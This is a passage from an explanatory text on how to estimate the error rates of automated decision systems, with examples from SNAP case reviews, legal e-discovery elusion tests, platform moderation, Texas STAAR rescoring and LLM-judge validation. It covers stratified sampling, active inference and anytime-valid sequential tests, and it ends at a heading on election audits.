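For negative cases, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a national error rate of 43.81% in fiscal year 2024, ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. This rate isn't directly comparable to the payment error rate, which is about a quarter as high, because it counts cases instead of dollars and includes procedural errors, such as a late or unclear notice to the household. The agency's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the fiscal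 year 2023 rate of 44.5% and shows that the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases. Including procedural errors is like the tax company counting a correct rejection as an error because the evaluator gave a confusing explanation.

The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), an advocacy group, misreads the rate in another way. FRAC (2026) writes that in states with a rate above 50%, more than half of eligible applicants and participants wrongfully lost or were denied benefits. But the rate includes procedural errors, and it is a share of refusals, not of eligible people. Suppose 100,000 households are eligible, and a state refuses 10,000, 1,700 of them wrongly. Then 17% of refusals are wrongful, but only 1.7% of eligible households were refused.

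FRAC is right that the payment error rate can't reveal wrongful refusals. A state that refused everyone would make no payments and so no payment errors. This matters more now because, from October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more may have to fund 5% to 15% of benefits themselves, while no comparable charge applies to wrongful refusals. Nine states, including Nebraska at 5.9%, were below 6% in 2025, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). With samples of this size, a different random draw could easily have put Nebraska at 6% or more.

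Both SNAP samples have gaps. The active sample leaves out households under investigation for deliberately breaking the rules, which probably have more errors than most. The negative sample leaves out people who withdrew their applications before a decision. According to FRAC, if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state denies the application because the interview wasn't completed and records the denial as proper. Neither sample includes eligible people who never applied.

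### The elusion test in legal document review

In a large US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks or classifies the documents, lawyers read those it selects, and nobody reads most of the rest. Selecting a document corresponds to accepting an output, and setting it aside to rejecting one. The main concern here is wrongful rejection, because the other side never receives a relevant document that the software sets aside.

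In an elusion test, a lawyer who knows the case reads a random sample of the set-aside documents to measure elusion, the share of set-aside documents that are relevant. Elusion is the same as the wrongful rejection share.

Suppose the software sets aside 400,000 of 500,000 documents, and lawyers find 6,000 relevant documents among the other 100,000. They then sample 1,500 of the set-aside documents and find 15 relevant ones. Elusion is 15 / 1,500, or 1%, so the software has missed about 0.01 × 400,000 = 4,000 relevant documents. The search has found 6,000 of about 10,000 relevant documents, or 60%. Lawyers call this share recall, and it is the same as sensitivity if the lawyers judge relevance correctly.

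An elusion of only 1% here means that 40% of the relevant documents are missing. If the lawyers had found 60,000 relevant documents, the same elusion would imply a recall of 94%. The side that ran the search should therefore report recall along with elusion, and the uncertainty in both. The exact 95% interval for 15 documents in 1,500 is about 0.56% to 1.64%, which is roughly 2,200 to 6,600 missed documents. With 6,000 found, recall could be from 48% to 73%.

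In 2018, a US federal court went beyond a simple elusion test in an antitrust case against chicken producers. Its protocol for software-assisted review called for a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 the software had excluded from review. An expert on the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from, so the expert couldn't simply confirm the earlier decisions. This tests the human reviewers as well as the software.

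Parties to a lawsuit often keep such results confidential, so no representative error rate exists. The sample also covers only collected documents. If a company never searched an executive's phone, or removed documents with a keyword filter before running the software, an elusion test of the remaining documents won't find the missing ones.

### Posts left up and posts removed

A moderation system accepts a post by leaving it up. A false acceptance is a rule-breaking post that stays up, and a wrongful rejection is a harmless post that the platform removes.

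Platforms often measure the first kind of error by its prevalence, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines as the share of all views that went to rule-breaking content. Meta samples views instead of posts, and human reviewers label the content viewed. A post with a million views is therefore a million times as likely to be selected as a post with one view. This makes sense if the harm comes from people seeing the post.

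Suppose a platform's software reviews 10 million posts. It removes 100,000 and leaves up 9.9 million, of which 50,000 (0.5%) break the rules. The posts left up receive a billion views. If the rule-breaking posts average 20 views each, they account for a million views, so prevalence is 0.1%. If five of them spread widely and gain a million views each, prevalence rises to about 0.6%, although the share of rule-breaking posts hasn't changed. A simple random sample of posts would almost certainly miss all five.

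Measuring rare violations requires very large samples. Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about eight violations, giving a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.16%. For some types of violation, Meta therefore samples more heavily where a violation is more likely and adjusts the weights to compensate. A later section covers similar methods, including auditors' sampling by monetary value.

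To find out how often it removes harmless posts, a platform has to recheck a sample of removals. The share that were justified is the precision of its removals, and the rest is the wrongful rejection share. Meta reported a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of content overall. Someone whose post was removed would care more about the precision, which implies that up to one in ten removals on Facebook were wrong.

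Meta's own rules determine what counts as an error in both measurements. Meta relaxed several of those rules in January 2025, so some posts that would have counted towards prevalence in 2024 no longer do. An outside reader can't tell from the published rate alone how much of a change comes from better moderation and how much from different rules.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Platforms have had to collect data for a common reporting template since July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026.

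The Act doesn't define "accuracy" or "rate of error". Some platforms have reported the share of automated removals that they later reversed, while others have had people recheck a sample. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 posts removed by the platform above were harmless. Users appealed against 4,000 removals, and the platform reversed 2,000 of them. The platform could report any of the following as its error rate.

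| What the platform divides | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts left up / all posts left up | 0.5% |
| Wrong decisions of both kinds / all posts reviewed | 0.6% |
| Removals reversed on appeal / all removals | 2% |
| Harmless posts removed / all removals | 10% |
| Rule-breaking posts left up / all rule-breaking posts | 36% |
| Removals reversed on appeal / all appeals | 50% |

Comparing one platform's 2% with another's 10% would therefore be meaningless without knowing how each calculated its figure. The two rates that use appeals also depend on how easy it is to appeal. If the platform hid its appeal button and half as many people used it, the reported error rate could fall from 2% to 1% with no change in the software. A regulator that wanted comparable figures could require platforms to check random samples of posts left up and of automated removals, and to publish the number of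 checks and the reviewers' instructions with the results.

### Why appeals can't replace a sample

Appeals take little effort to run because the people affected choose which cases to bring, but they mostly contest decisions that went against them. A customer whose question the tax company declined to answer may complain, but one who received a plausible wrong answer may not notice the error. Under the Digital Services Act, people who report a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up, but a rule-breaking post may go unreported if its audience likes it.

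Texas provides an unusually large example. An automated engine scores most written answers on the state's standardised school tests, known as STAAR, and schools can ask for a person to rescore a test. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that schools made 64,489 requests for reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier. The state raised more than 13,300 scores. It lowered none, because its rules don't allow a review to reduce a score (*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, News-Journal, 2025).

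About 21% of the requests led to a higher score, but that is not the share of all tests that were scored too low, because schools chose tests whose scores they expected to rise. They had good reason to be selective, since a district pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't improve, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. Dividing 13,300 by the 3.2 million students who took the tests gives 0.4%, but that is the error rate only if every uncontested score was right.

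The success rate also varied widely with what each district submitted. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% received higher scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). A smaller district told KSAT that scores changed on 29% of the reading tests it submitted for younger students and 8% of those for high-school English (*Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide*, 2026). Another district submitted four tests and had three scores raised.

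Even if the first grader is as good as the second, many scores will rise on a rescore. Suppose every grader's score is one point too low, exactly right or one point too high, with equal probability. A second grader would give a higher score than the first a third of the time and a lower one a third of the time. If the state keeps only the increases, the final scores are on average 0.44 points too high. In 2025, a Texas court rejected a challenge to the automated scoring and noted that a rescore can show whether two graders agree, but not necessarily which of them was right.

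Menchaca reports that people had originally scored 42% of the tests that went up, although they score only about a quarter of responses. The engine therefore wasn't responsible for all the increases. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the engine sends people unusual answers and those near the border between two scores. These are harder to grade consistently, so the 42% figure doesn't prove that people are worse graders.

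In December 2025 the state began rescoring some essays without a request, but only for students within one point of the next performance level up (Texas Education Agency, 2026). Suppose 1,000 students are just below a passing score and 1,000 just above it, and an accurate rescore would move 100 from each group across the line. The number passing is correct at first because the errors cancel, as they did in the tax company's pass rate. Rescoring only the lower group corrects 100 real mistakes but leaves the number passing 100 too high.

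In a separate 2026 review that didn't depend on complaints, experts checked short typed answers on more than 1.6 million exams. The engine had scored none of these answers. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit and that no scores would go down. The state may reasonably want to spare students a late reduction, but it could still record how many scores would have fallen and so learn how often its scoring was too generous.

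Appeals help show where to look for scoring errors. In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that Texas schools submitted for rescoring received higher scores, according to News-Journal, compared with 28% of submitted tests overall. That gap is a good reason to draw a random sample of third-grade tests, including high scores that nobody contested. Texas already has people score at least a quarter of responses and uses the results to monitor the automated scoring engine. If the state chooses enough of those responses at random, it can estimate how often the engine scores too high as well as too low.

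## Choosing which accepted outputs to check

Appeals and the evaluator's own scores are both clues to where the evaluator is likely to be wrong. Whether the lawyer should follow these clues depends on whether the company wants to measure its false acceptance share or find bad answers.

Suppose the company's evaluator gives each answer a score as well as a verdict. Of the 6,000 accepted answers, 5,000 have high scores and 1,000 only just passed. Bad answers make up 6% of the high-scoring group and 30% of the low-scoring group, so each group contains 300 of them, and the overall false acceptance share is still 10%. The lawyer keeps 100 of her 300 checks for rejected answers, which leaves 200 for accepted ones.

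### Clues to a likely error

Many language-model judges give a grade on a scale instead of a pass or fail. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues had three models grade how relevant documents were to search queries, then looked for what best predicted whether a person would give the same grade. The grade itself was the best single predictor for every model and document collection. It did better than the probability the model assigned to that grade, although using both was slightly better. A company whose evaluator has several passing grades could start by treating each one as a separate group.

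If a second evaluator rejects some of the answers that the first one accepted, the lawyer has good reason to check those. But she can't skip the answers that both accept, because evaluators tend to miss the same mistakes, as Iyengar found on MATH-500.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use agreement between models differently, to pick a sample that resembles the whole collection. To estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's scores, they draw 20 random sets of outputs, calculate how well the judge agrees with other models on each set, and have people label the set where that agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. On average, the estimate's error was 18.7% lower than with an ordinary random sample. Unell and colleagues accept some bias in return for less noise, so a standard confidence interval may not be valid. The method also doesn't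 estimate the share of accepted outputs that are bad.

Novelty matters because an answer unlike any the lawyer has read may contain a kind of mistake she hasn't seen. Stakes matter because a mistake about a large estate does more damage than one about a small refund, even if it's no more likely.

### Measuring errors and finding them

The table compares five ways to choose the 200 answers. As before, the variances treat the groups as much larger than the samples.

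| Method | High-scoring answers read | Low-scoring answers read | Bad answers found, on average | Variance per check | 95% margin on the overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 167 | about 33 | 20 | 0.090 | 4.2 points |
| In proportion to group size | 167 | 33 | 20 | 0.082 | 4.0 points |
| Best split for measurement | 144 | 56 | 25 | 0.075 | 3.8 points |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 36 | 0.090 | 4.2 points |
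| Low-scoring answers only | 0 | 200 | 60 | – | – |

The scores make measurement only a little more precise, since even the best split is as precise as about 240 simple random checks. They help much more with finding errors, because the lawyer finds three times as many bad answers if she reads only low-scoring ones.

However, the company can't tell from those 60 bad answers how many of the 5,000 high-scoring answers are bad. If it applied the 30% rate to the whole list, it would expect 1,800 bad answers, three times the true number. Even if it knew that exactly 30% of the low-scoring answers were bad, the overall share of bad answers could be anywhere from 5%, if every high-scoring answer is good, to 88%, if every one is bad. Reading more low-scoring answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the lawyer would still miss half of the bad answers if she read all 1,000.

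An equal split is a reasonable compromise in this example. It is exactly as precise as a simple random sample, and it finds 36 bad answers instead of 20. These results depend on the example's numbers, and an equal split can do much worse when some groups are tiny.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the company divides the list into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. The formulas used earlier to divide checks between accepted and rejected answers work for any set of groups. If W is a group's share of the list, f its false acceptance share and x its share of the checks, the variance per check is

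sum of W²f(1 − f)/x

With proportional allocation, x equals W, and the formula reduces to the sum of Wf(1 − f). For the company this is 0.833 × 0.0564 + 0.167 × 0.21 = 0.082. Neyman allocation makes x proportional to W√(f(1 − f)). The variance per check is then

(sum of W√(f(1 − f)))² = (0.198 + 0.076)² = 0.075

The gain is small because proportional allocation removes only the random variation in how many answers come from each group. Most of the random error comes from which answers the lawyer draws within a group, and the company's scores leave a lot of variation within each group. A score that better separated good answers from bad ones would help much more. If 1.2% of high-scoring answers and 54% of low-scoring ones were bad, the overall share of bad answers would still be 10%, but Neyman allocation would cut the variance per check to 0.030.

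Stratification doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. Even if the high-scoring answers had an inflated confidence of 99%, the estimate would still be unbiased, because the company uses the scores only to form groups and gets the error rates from the lawyer's grades. Choi and colleagues also show that when nothing is known about the groups' error rates, proportional allocation gives the strongest guarantee of its kind against a large estimation error.

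Neyman allocation requires a guess at each group's error rate. The company can get one from a small first round of checks, but simply pooling that round with the second tends to make the share of bad answers look too low. Suppose the first ten low-scoring answers all turn out to be good by chance. The group then appears to vary little, so the rule assigns it few further checks, and the ten lucky results make up a large part of the group's final average. If the first round instead happens to find unusually many bad answers, the group gets more checks, which dilute the unlucky results.

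To avoid this bias, Choi and colleagues count the first-round results as known and use only the second round to estimate the rest of the group. If the lawyer finds 3 bad answers among the first 10, and 14 among 50 drawn from the remaining 990, the estimate for the whole group is 3 + 990 × 14/50, or about 280 bad answers.

### Unequal chances of selection

The company can also give every answer its own chance of selection. To estimate the false acceptance share, it then uses the same weights that correct for verification bias, one divided by each answer's inclusion probability π:

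estimated share = (1/N) × sum of 1/π over the bad answers found

N is the number of accepted answers. Under the best split in the table, a high-scoring answer has a 2.9% chance of selection and a low-scoring one has a 5.6% chance, so each bad answer found in the sample counts as about 35 bad answers if it scored high and about 18 if it scored low. The estimate is right on average whatever the selection probabilities are, as long as none is zero and the company records them when it draws the sample.

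Auditors use this idea in monetary-unit sampling, where the sampling unit is a dollar in the accounts instead of an invoice. The auditor divides the total value by the number of selections to get a sampling interval, picks a random dollar in the first interval and takes the dollar at the same position in every later one. The auditor then examines the whole invoice containing each selected dollar. An invoice's chance of selection is its value divided by the interval, and any invoice at least as large as the interval is certain to be checked.

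Suppose the tax company's 6,000 answers concern $60 million of tax. With 200 selections, the interval is $300,000. An answer about $3,000 has a 1% chance of selection, one about $150,000 has a 50% chance, and the lawyer reads every answer about $300,000 or more. A selected $3,000 answer represents $300,000 of errors if it is completely wrong, and $30,000 if only a tenth of the amount is wrong. If she finds no errors, the rule of three puts the upper bound on errors at 1.5% of the money, or $900,000. Meta's sampling works the same way, with views in place of dollars.

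This method estimates the share of money affected by errors, which may be very different from the share of answers that are bad. It also depends on the recorded amounts. An invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is a tenth as likely to be checked as it should be, and one recorded at zero is never checked. If the company weighted its selection by the tax figure in each answer, it would never check an answer that wrongly told a customer that no tax was due. It should use something that the answer can't distort, such as the income stated in the customer's question.

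### When one error dominates the estimate

Very small inclusion probabilities make an estimate unreliable. Suppose 2,000 of the high-scoring answers have scores near the maximum, and 1% of these, or 20 answers, are bad. Because the scores are so high, the company gives each answer only a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so the lawyer will read about two of the 2,000.

About 98% of the time, she will find none of the 20. Her estimate will then be slightly too low, and nothing in the sample will show it. The other 2% of the time, she will find one, which will count as 1,000 bad answers and add 16.7 percentage points to an estimate that should be about 10%.

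The estimate is still right on average, but that doesn't help much when a company draws only one sample. The 20 answers are only 3% of all the bad ones, but they add a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than the 1.9 points for the entire error of the best stratified sample in the table.

Setting a minimum chance of selection, or probability floor, limits how much one surprising error can change the estimate. One way to set it is to average each answer's chance with the chance it would have in a simple random sample. With 200 checks for 6,000 answers, the simple random chance is 1 in 30, so after averaging every answer has at least a 1 in 60 chance. One surprising error then adds at most one point to the estimate, and the random error from the 20 answers falls from 2.4 points to about 0.6. But the lawyer has to read about 34 of the 2,000 answers instead of two, and nearly all of them will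 be good. Keeping to 200 checks also requires lowering the chances of other answers, which the averaging does automatically.

### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine unequal chances of selection with a prediction for every item. For the company, the prediction p would be the estimated probability that an answer is bad. The estimated share is

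(1/N) × sum over all answers of [p + (b − p)c/π]

where c is 1 if the lawyer checks the answer and 0 if not, and b is 1 if she finds it bad and 0 if good. The first term gives the average prediction, and the second corrects it using the checked answers. Suppose an answer has a predicted probability of 0.06 and a 3% chance of selection. If the lawyer reads it and finds it bad, she adds 0.94/0.03, or about 31, to the estimated number of bad answers. If she finds it good, she subtracts two. With equal chances for all answers, this becomes the prediction-powered inference described earlier.

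For a fixed list, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) × sum over all answers of (b − p)²(1/π − 1)

An answer adds a lot to the variance if its prediction is badly wrong and its chance of selection is small, as with the 20 confident errors above. The variance is lowest when each answer's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of its prediction error. If the predictions are accurate probabilities, that size is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.24 for the high-scoring answers and 0.46 for the low-scoring ones. Low-scoring answers should therefore have about 1.9 times the chance of high-scoring ones. This is the same as Neyman allocation, so for two groups active inference also gives a variance per check of 0.075. Unlike Neyman allocation, active inference can use a different chance for every score, without sorting answers into groups.

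In practice nobody knows how large each error will be, so the company has to use a substitute for that size. For pass-or-fail outcomes, Zrnic and Candès make the chance of checking an answer proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is 0.12 for high-scoring answers and 0.60 for low-scoring ones. Each low-scoring answer is then five times as likely to be checked, but there are five times as many high-scoring answers, so the lawyer would read 100 from each group. The variance per check would be 0.090, no better than with a simple random sample.

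Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the chosen chances of checking each item with equal chances, because a model may report almost no uncertainty about an item it has got wrong. The mix can be tuned on past data, and their default when items arrive one at a time is half and half. In the company's case, this would mean checking 133 high-scoring answers and 67 low-scoring ones, with a variance per check of 0.076. The mix therefore keeps nearly all of the possible gain while giving every item a minimum chance of being checked. In the best case among their experiments on opinion polls, census data and proteins, active inference needed over 80% fewer labels than a sample that didn't use predictions.

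Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that choosing items by a model's uncertainty can give noisier results than choosing them at random. This happened when they estimated approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a survey taken after the 2020 US election, using a predictive model trained on little data. The method also had trouble in three tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence, including estimating how many news headlines contained misinformation. That confidence was often too high, so some items had a tiny chance of selection and the confidence intervals were often wide.

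Their remedy is to choose a point between the uncertainty-based chances and equal ones, depending on how reliable the uncertainty seems to be. They make each item's chance proportional to

π^(1 − ρ) × u^ρ

where u is the equal chance and ρ runs from 0 (uncertainty alone) to 1 (a uniform sample). They estimate the prediction errors from a first batch of labels, and then choose the ρ that gives the lowest variance if those estimates are wrong in the most damaging way within a set limit. With few early labels, the result is close to a uniform sample. In their tests, this was almost never worse than uniform sampling or ordinary active inference, and it was sometimes much better than both.

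### How the methods compare in tests

Li and colleagues used a uniform sample as their baseline, but a company with scores could use simple stratification instead. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* tests whether more elaborate methods beat simple stratification. The paper uses three datasets of human preferences between model responses, and human judgments of whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those for the items each method selected, and compare the method's estimate with the result from all the labels.

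The baseline divided the items into ten groups by score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, labeling a quarter of the items in total. Without the score groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and more than twice as high for over half of the question-answering systems.

Further refinements added little or were risky. Using the scores to correct the estimate, as prediction-powered inference does, reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, even with the best possible linear correction for each group. The reduction was small because the grouping already used most of the information in the scores.

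Moving checks towards groups where the scores implied more uncertainty had much larger effects. For the 19 question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The best result came from a system whose five lowest-scoring groups had no variation in the human labels, so moving checks away from them added no error. In the worst case, the rule cut the top group's checks from 25 to five because its scores were close to 1, but people had approved only 77% of its answers.

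In the paper's tests, artificially making the scores more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 cases, while making them less confident reduced it in 20. A company that wants to use Neyman allocation without checking its evaluator's confidence could therefore choose an allocation partway between proportional and Neyman.

How well active inference did depended on the comparison. The robust version beat a uniform sample within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling within score groups for only four. Ordinary active inference, with a cap on the number of labels, beat proportional sampling for seven. The robust version also controls only the expected number of labels, and it used more labels than allotted in about 48% of runs. That is a problem for a company whose lawyer has time for only 200 checks.

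Using a first round of labels to allocate the remaining checks could improve the estimates but made the intervals less reliable. The best rule of this kind set each allocation halfway between the one based on the first round and the one based on the scores. Compared with using the scores alone, it reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on the preference datasets. When the researchers pooled both rounds, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Choi and colleagues' method of combining the rounds avoids the bias from pooling, but it increased the error by about 19% when the second round kept proportional allocation.

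A method that measures each system more accurately may be worse at identifying the best one. Allocating checks by the scores' uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it picked the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. The paper recommends starting with proportional sampling from five to ten score groups, fixed before labeling begins. Small budgets may need fewer groups. When 100 labels were split among 40 groups in one dataset, 30 of the groups received only two labels each.

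Choi and colleagues' results also favour proportional allocation. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's reported confidence and simulated checks of 200 answers. The true accuracy was 80.54%. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points with the same number of checks in each group, 2.46 with proportional allocation, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true error rates, which nobody would know in practice. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so an equal split was much worse than ignoring the reported confidence. Most answers fell into a few high-confidence groups, so an equal split put many checks in groups that hardly affected the overall estimate.

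Merlo and colleagues report larger savings from stratification, though these varied widely. They sampled until the estimated margin of error was small enough, a type of rule covered in a later section. To measure the average difference between a model's grades and human ones on one collection, they needed about 115 human labels with the best grouping, compared with 824 for simple random sampling. On another collection, grouping by grade alone reduced the number of labels by as little as 12%. When they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, stratification sometimes increased the number of labels needed, in one test from 1,298 to 3,025. The model had marked over 85% of the documents in that collection as irrelevant, and the formula for kappa also required a fair number of labels from the small remaining groups.

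### Ranking outputs to find errors

If the company only wants to find bad answers, it can rank the accepted answers by how useful it would be to check each one and have the lawyer check them in that order. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ranking to correct a judge that chooses the better of two responses. It estimates the probability q that a person would agree with each choice, asks people about some of the choices, updates its estimates and repeats. At the end, it reverses the judge's choice wherever q is below one half.

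The ranking adds four quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight:

- Uncertainty is 1 − |2q − 1|, which is highest when q is one half.
- Influence estimates how much a label would change the model that predicts agreement.
- Novelty is one minus the comparison's similarity to the most similar one that a person has already checked.
- Carried-over support measures how much evidence the system has already transferred to the comparison from similar ones it trusts.

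People then label the comparisons with the highest totals. On coding questions judged by GPT-5.4, about 101 human labels raised agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%.

The ranking contributed only a small part of the improvement. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full system gained 3.33 percentage points, and it still gained 2.80 when the comparisons shown to people were chosen at random. When Zhang and colleagues did not train the part of the system that represents each comparison, random choice gained 2.59 points and the ranking gained 1.17. A ranking that includes novelty and influence needs a good measure of which outputs are alike.

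The error rate among top-ranked outputs can't be applied to the rest. Suppose the lawyer reads the 200 answers at the top of a ranking and finds that 80 are bad. The other 5,800 had no chance of being selected, so no weighting can make the 200 represent them. The lawyer has shown only that at least 80 of the 6,000 answers, or 1.3%, are bad. The company also can't assume that the remaining answers are better than the 200. A ranking based on uncertainty puts the evaluator's confident mistakes near the bottom, and half of the bad answers in the company's list have high scores.

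### Combining random and targeted checks

The company can use some checks for measurement and the rest for finding errors. Suppose the lawyer first reads 100 answers drawn in proportion to group size, 83 with high scores and 17 with low ones. She then reads another 100 low-scoring answers. Across all 200 checks, she finds 40 bad answers on average, twice as many as she would with 200 random checks.

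How precisely the company can estimate the overall share depends on how it chose the second 100 answers. If it drew them at random from the remaining low-scoring answers, the lawyer has read a random sample of 117 from that group, and the company can use all 200 grades in its estimate. The margin of error is then 4.5 points, only slightly larger than the 4.2 points of a simple random sample. If employees picked the second 100 because they looked suspicious, the company can use only the first 100 grades, and the margin grows to 5.6 points.

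With a ranked list, the company can have the lawyer read all of the top 100 answers and draw the other 100 checks at random from the remaining 5,900. If she finds 45 bad answers in the top 100 and nine in the random sample, the estimated share of bad answers is (45 + 0.09 × 5,900)/6,000, or 9.6%. The 45 aren't scaled up because she read every answer in the top 100. Auditors similarly examine every very large transaction and sample the others.

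Random checks also test the ranking. If most of the bad answers in the random sample had high scores, the company knows that it is targeting the wrong answers. It can then use those bad answers to improve the ranking, as the US Internal Revenue Service does with its research audits. With targeted checks alone, the company would learn only about the kinds of answers it already suspected.

Removing 40 bad answers reduces the false acceptance share only from 10% to 9.4%, so targeted checks are more useful when they reveal a common cause. If ten of the bad answers use last year's tax threshold, the company can search all 6,000 answers for that threshold and correct every one that uses it. It then needs a new random sample to measure the remaining share. The corrections target the mistakes the lawyer found, so her old sample would now contain a smaller share of bad answers than the answers she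 hasn't read.

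## Checking continuously and deciding when to stop

The methods so far fix the number of checks in advance. In practice the lawyer reads one answer at a time, and the company may want to stop as soon as the results are clear, or to keep checking for as long as the evaluator runs. Ordinary intervals don't allow for either, but other methods do.

### Why repeated looks break ordinary intervals

Suppose exactly 5% of a very long list of accepted answers are bad, and the company will release the list once it can rule out a share that high. It recalculates the one-sided 95% upper bound after every check and stops when the bound is 5% or less. For example, it can stop at 59 checks if the lawyer has found no bad answers, at 93 if she has found one, or at 124 if she has found two. As with the 34 extra checks in the earlier example, the company gets another chance to pass the list wrongly at each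 of these points.

| Most checks the company will make | Chance of wrongly releasing the list |
|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 9.3% |
| 181 | 11.7% |
| 300 | 14.8% |

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that anyone who keeps recalculating a p-value, with no limit on the number of checks, will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Two-sided intervals have the same problem. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 agent runs and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. Every interval contained the true success rate in only 53.5% of the streams.

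Stopping when the estimate is precise enough, as Merlo and colleagues did, is less risky than stopping when the result looks good. But the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when every checked answer is good, so the company might still stop too early after a short lucky run. A minimum sample size makes this less likely.

Bayesian statisticians reject part of this argument. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes software for ending model evaluations early, relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on why someone stopped collecting data. But following that principle doesn't limit how often a company with a bad evaluator would pass, which a customer or regulator may want to know. The order of the items also matters. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that Inspect, a framework for evaluating models, can shuffle test items but doesn't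 do so by default. If the easy questions come first, an evaluation that stops early may not reach the hard ones.

### A test that allows stopping at any time

To test whether the false acceptance share is at least 5%, the company can start with an imaginary capital of 1 and bet against that hypothesis. After each check, it multiplies the capital by

1 + b(0.05 − x)

where x is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, and b is the size of the bet. If the capital reaches 20, the company stops and concludes that the share is below 5%.

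With b = 0.5, each good answer multiplies the capital by 1.025 and each bad one by 0.525. The capital passes 20 after 122 clean checks, and offsetting a bad answer takes about 26 more. The largest permitted bet is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, because anything larger could make the capital negative. With that bet, 59 clean checks are enough, the same number as in a fixed sample, but one bad answer permanently reduces the capital to zero.

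| Bet (b) | Checks needed with no bad answers | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 242 | 264 | 287 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 149 | 176 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 114 | 152 |
| 1.05 (the maximum) | 59 | never | never |
| Fixed sample, for comparison | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The guarantee follows from the average effect of a check. If exactly 5% of answers are bad, each check multiplies the capital by an average of 0.95(1 + 0.05b) + 0.05(1 − 0.95b), which is 1. If more are bad, the average is below 1. The expected capital therefore never exceeds 1, however the company decides when to stop, as long as it uses only results it has already seen. The chance of reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because the capital is never negative and a higher chance would push its expected value above 1. So the risk of wrongly passing is at most 5%, even if the company looks at the results after every check.

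This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) combines an e-process with selective sampling to evaluate language models with fewer labels. A method is anytime-valid if its guarantee holds at every stopping point.

The company may change b between checks, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the next grade. If it expects a share p, the bet that makes the capital grow fastest is (0.05 − p)/0.0475. For p = 1% this is 0.84, and if the guess is right, the test takes about 120 checks on average. The fixed plan described earlier, which allows four bad answers, takes 181. A wrong guess doesn't affect the guarantee, but it can make the test much slower. With b = 0.5, the test takes about 170 checks on average if the true share is 1%, and 650 if it is 3%. If the true share is above 3.7%, the capital tends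 to shrink with this bet, so the company will probably never pass, even if its evaluator is within the limit. It should therefore set a maximum number of checks and treat a test that reaches it as undecided.

To show that the share is above 5%, the company needs a separate test, which multiplies its capital by 1 + b(x − 0.05). It can also test every possible share at once and keep the shares whose tests have not reached a capital of 20. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true share with 95% probability. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. If the company spreads its starting capital evenly over bets suited to every share from 0% to 100%, the interval after 30 bad answers in 300 checks is 5.0% to 17.1%. The exact interval for a single look is 6.8% to 14.0%.

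### Risk-limiting audits of elections

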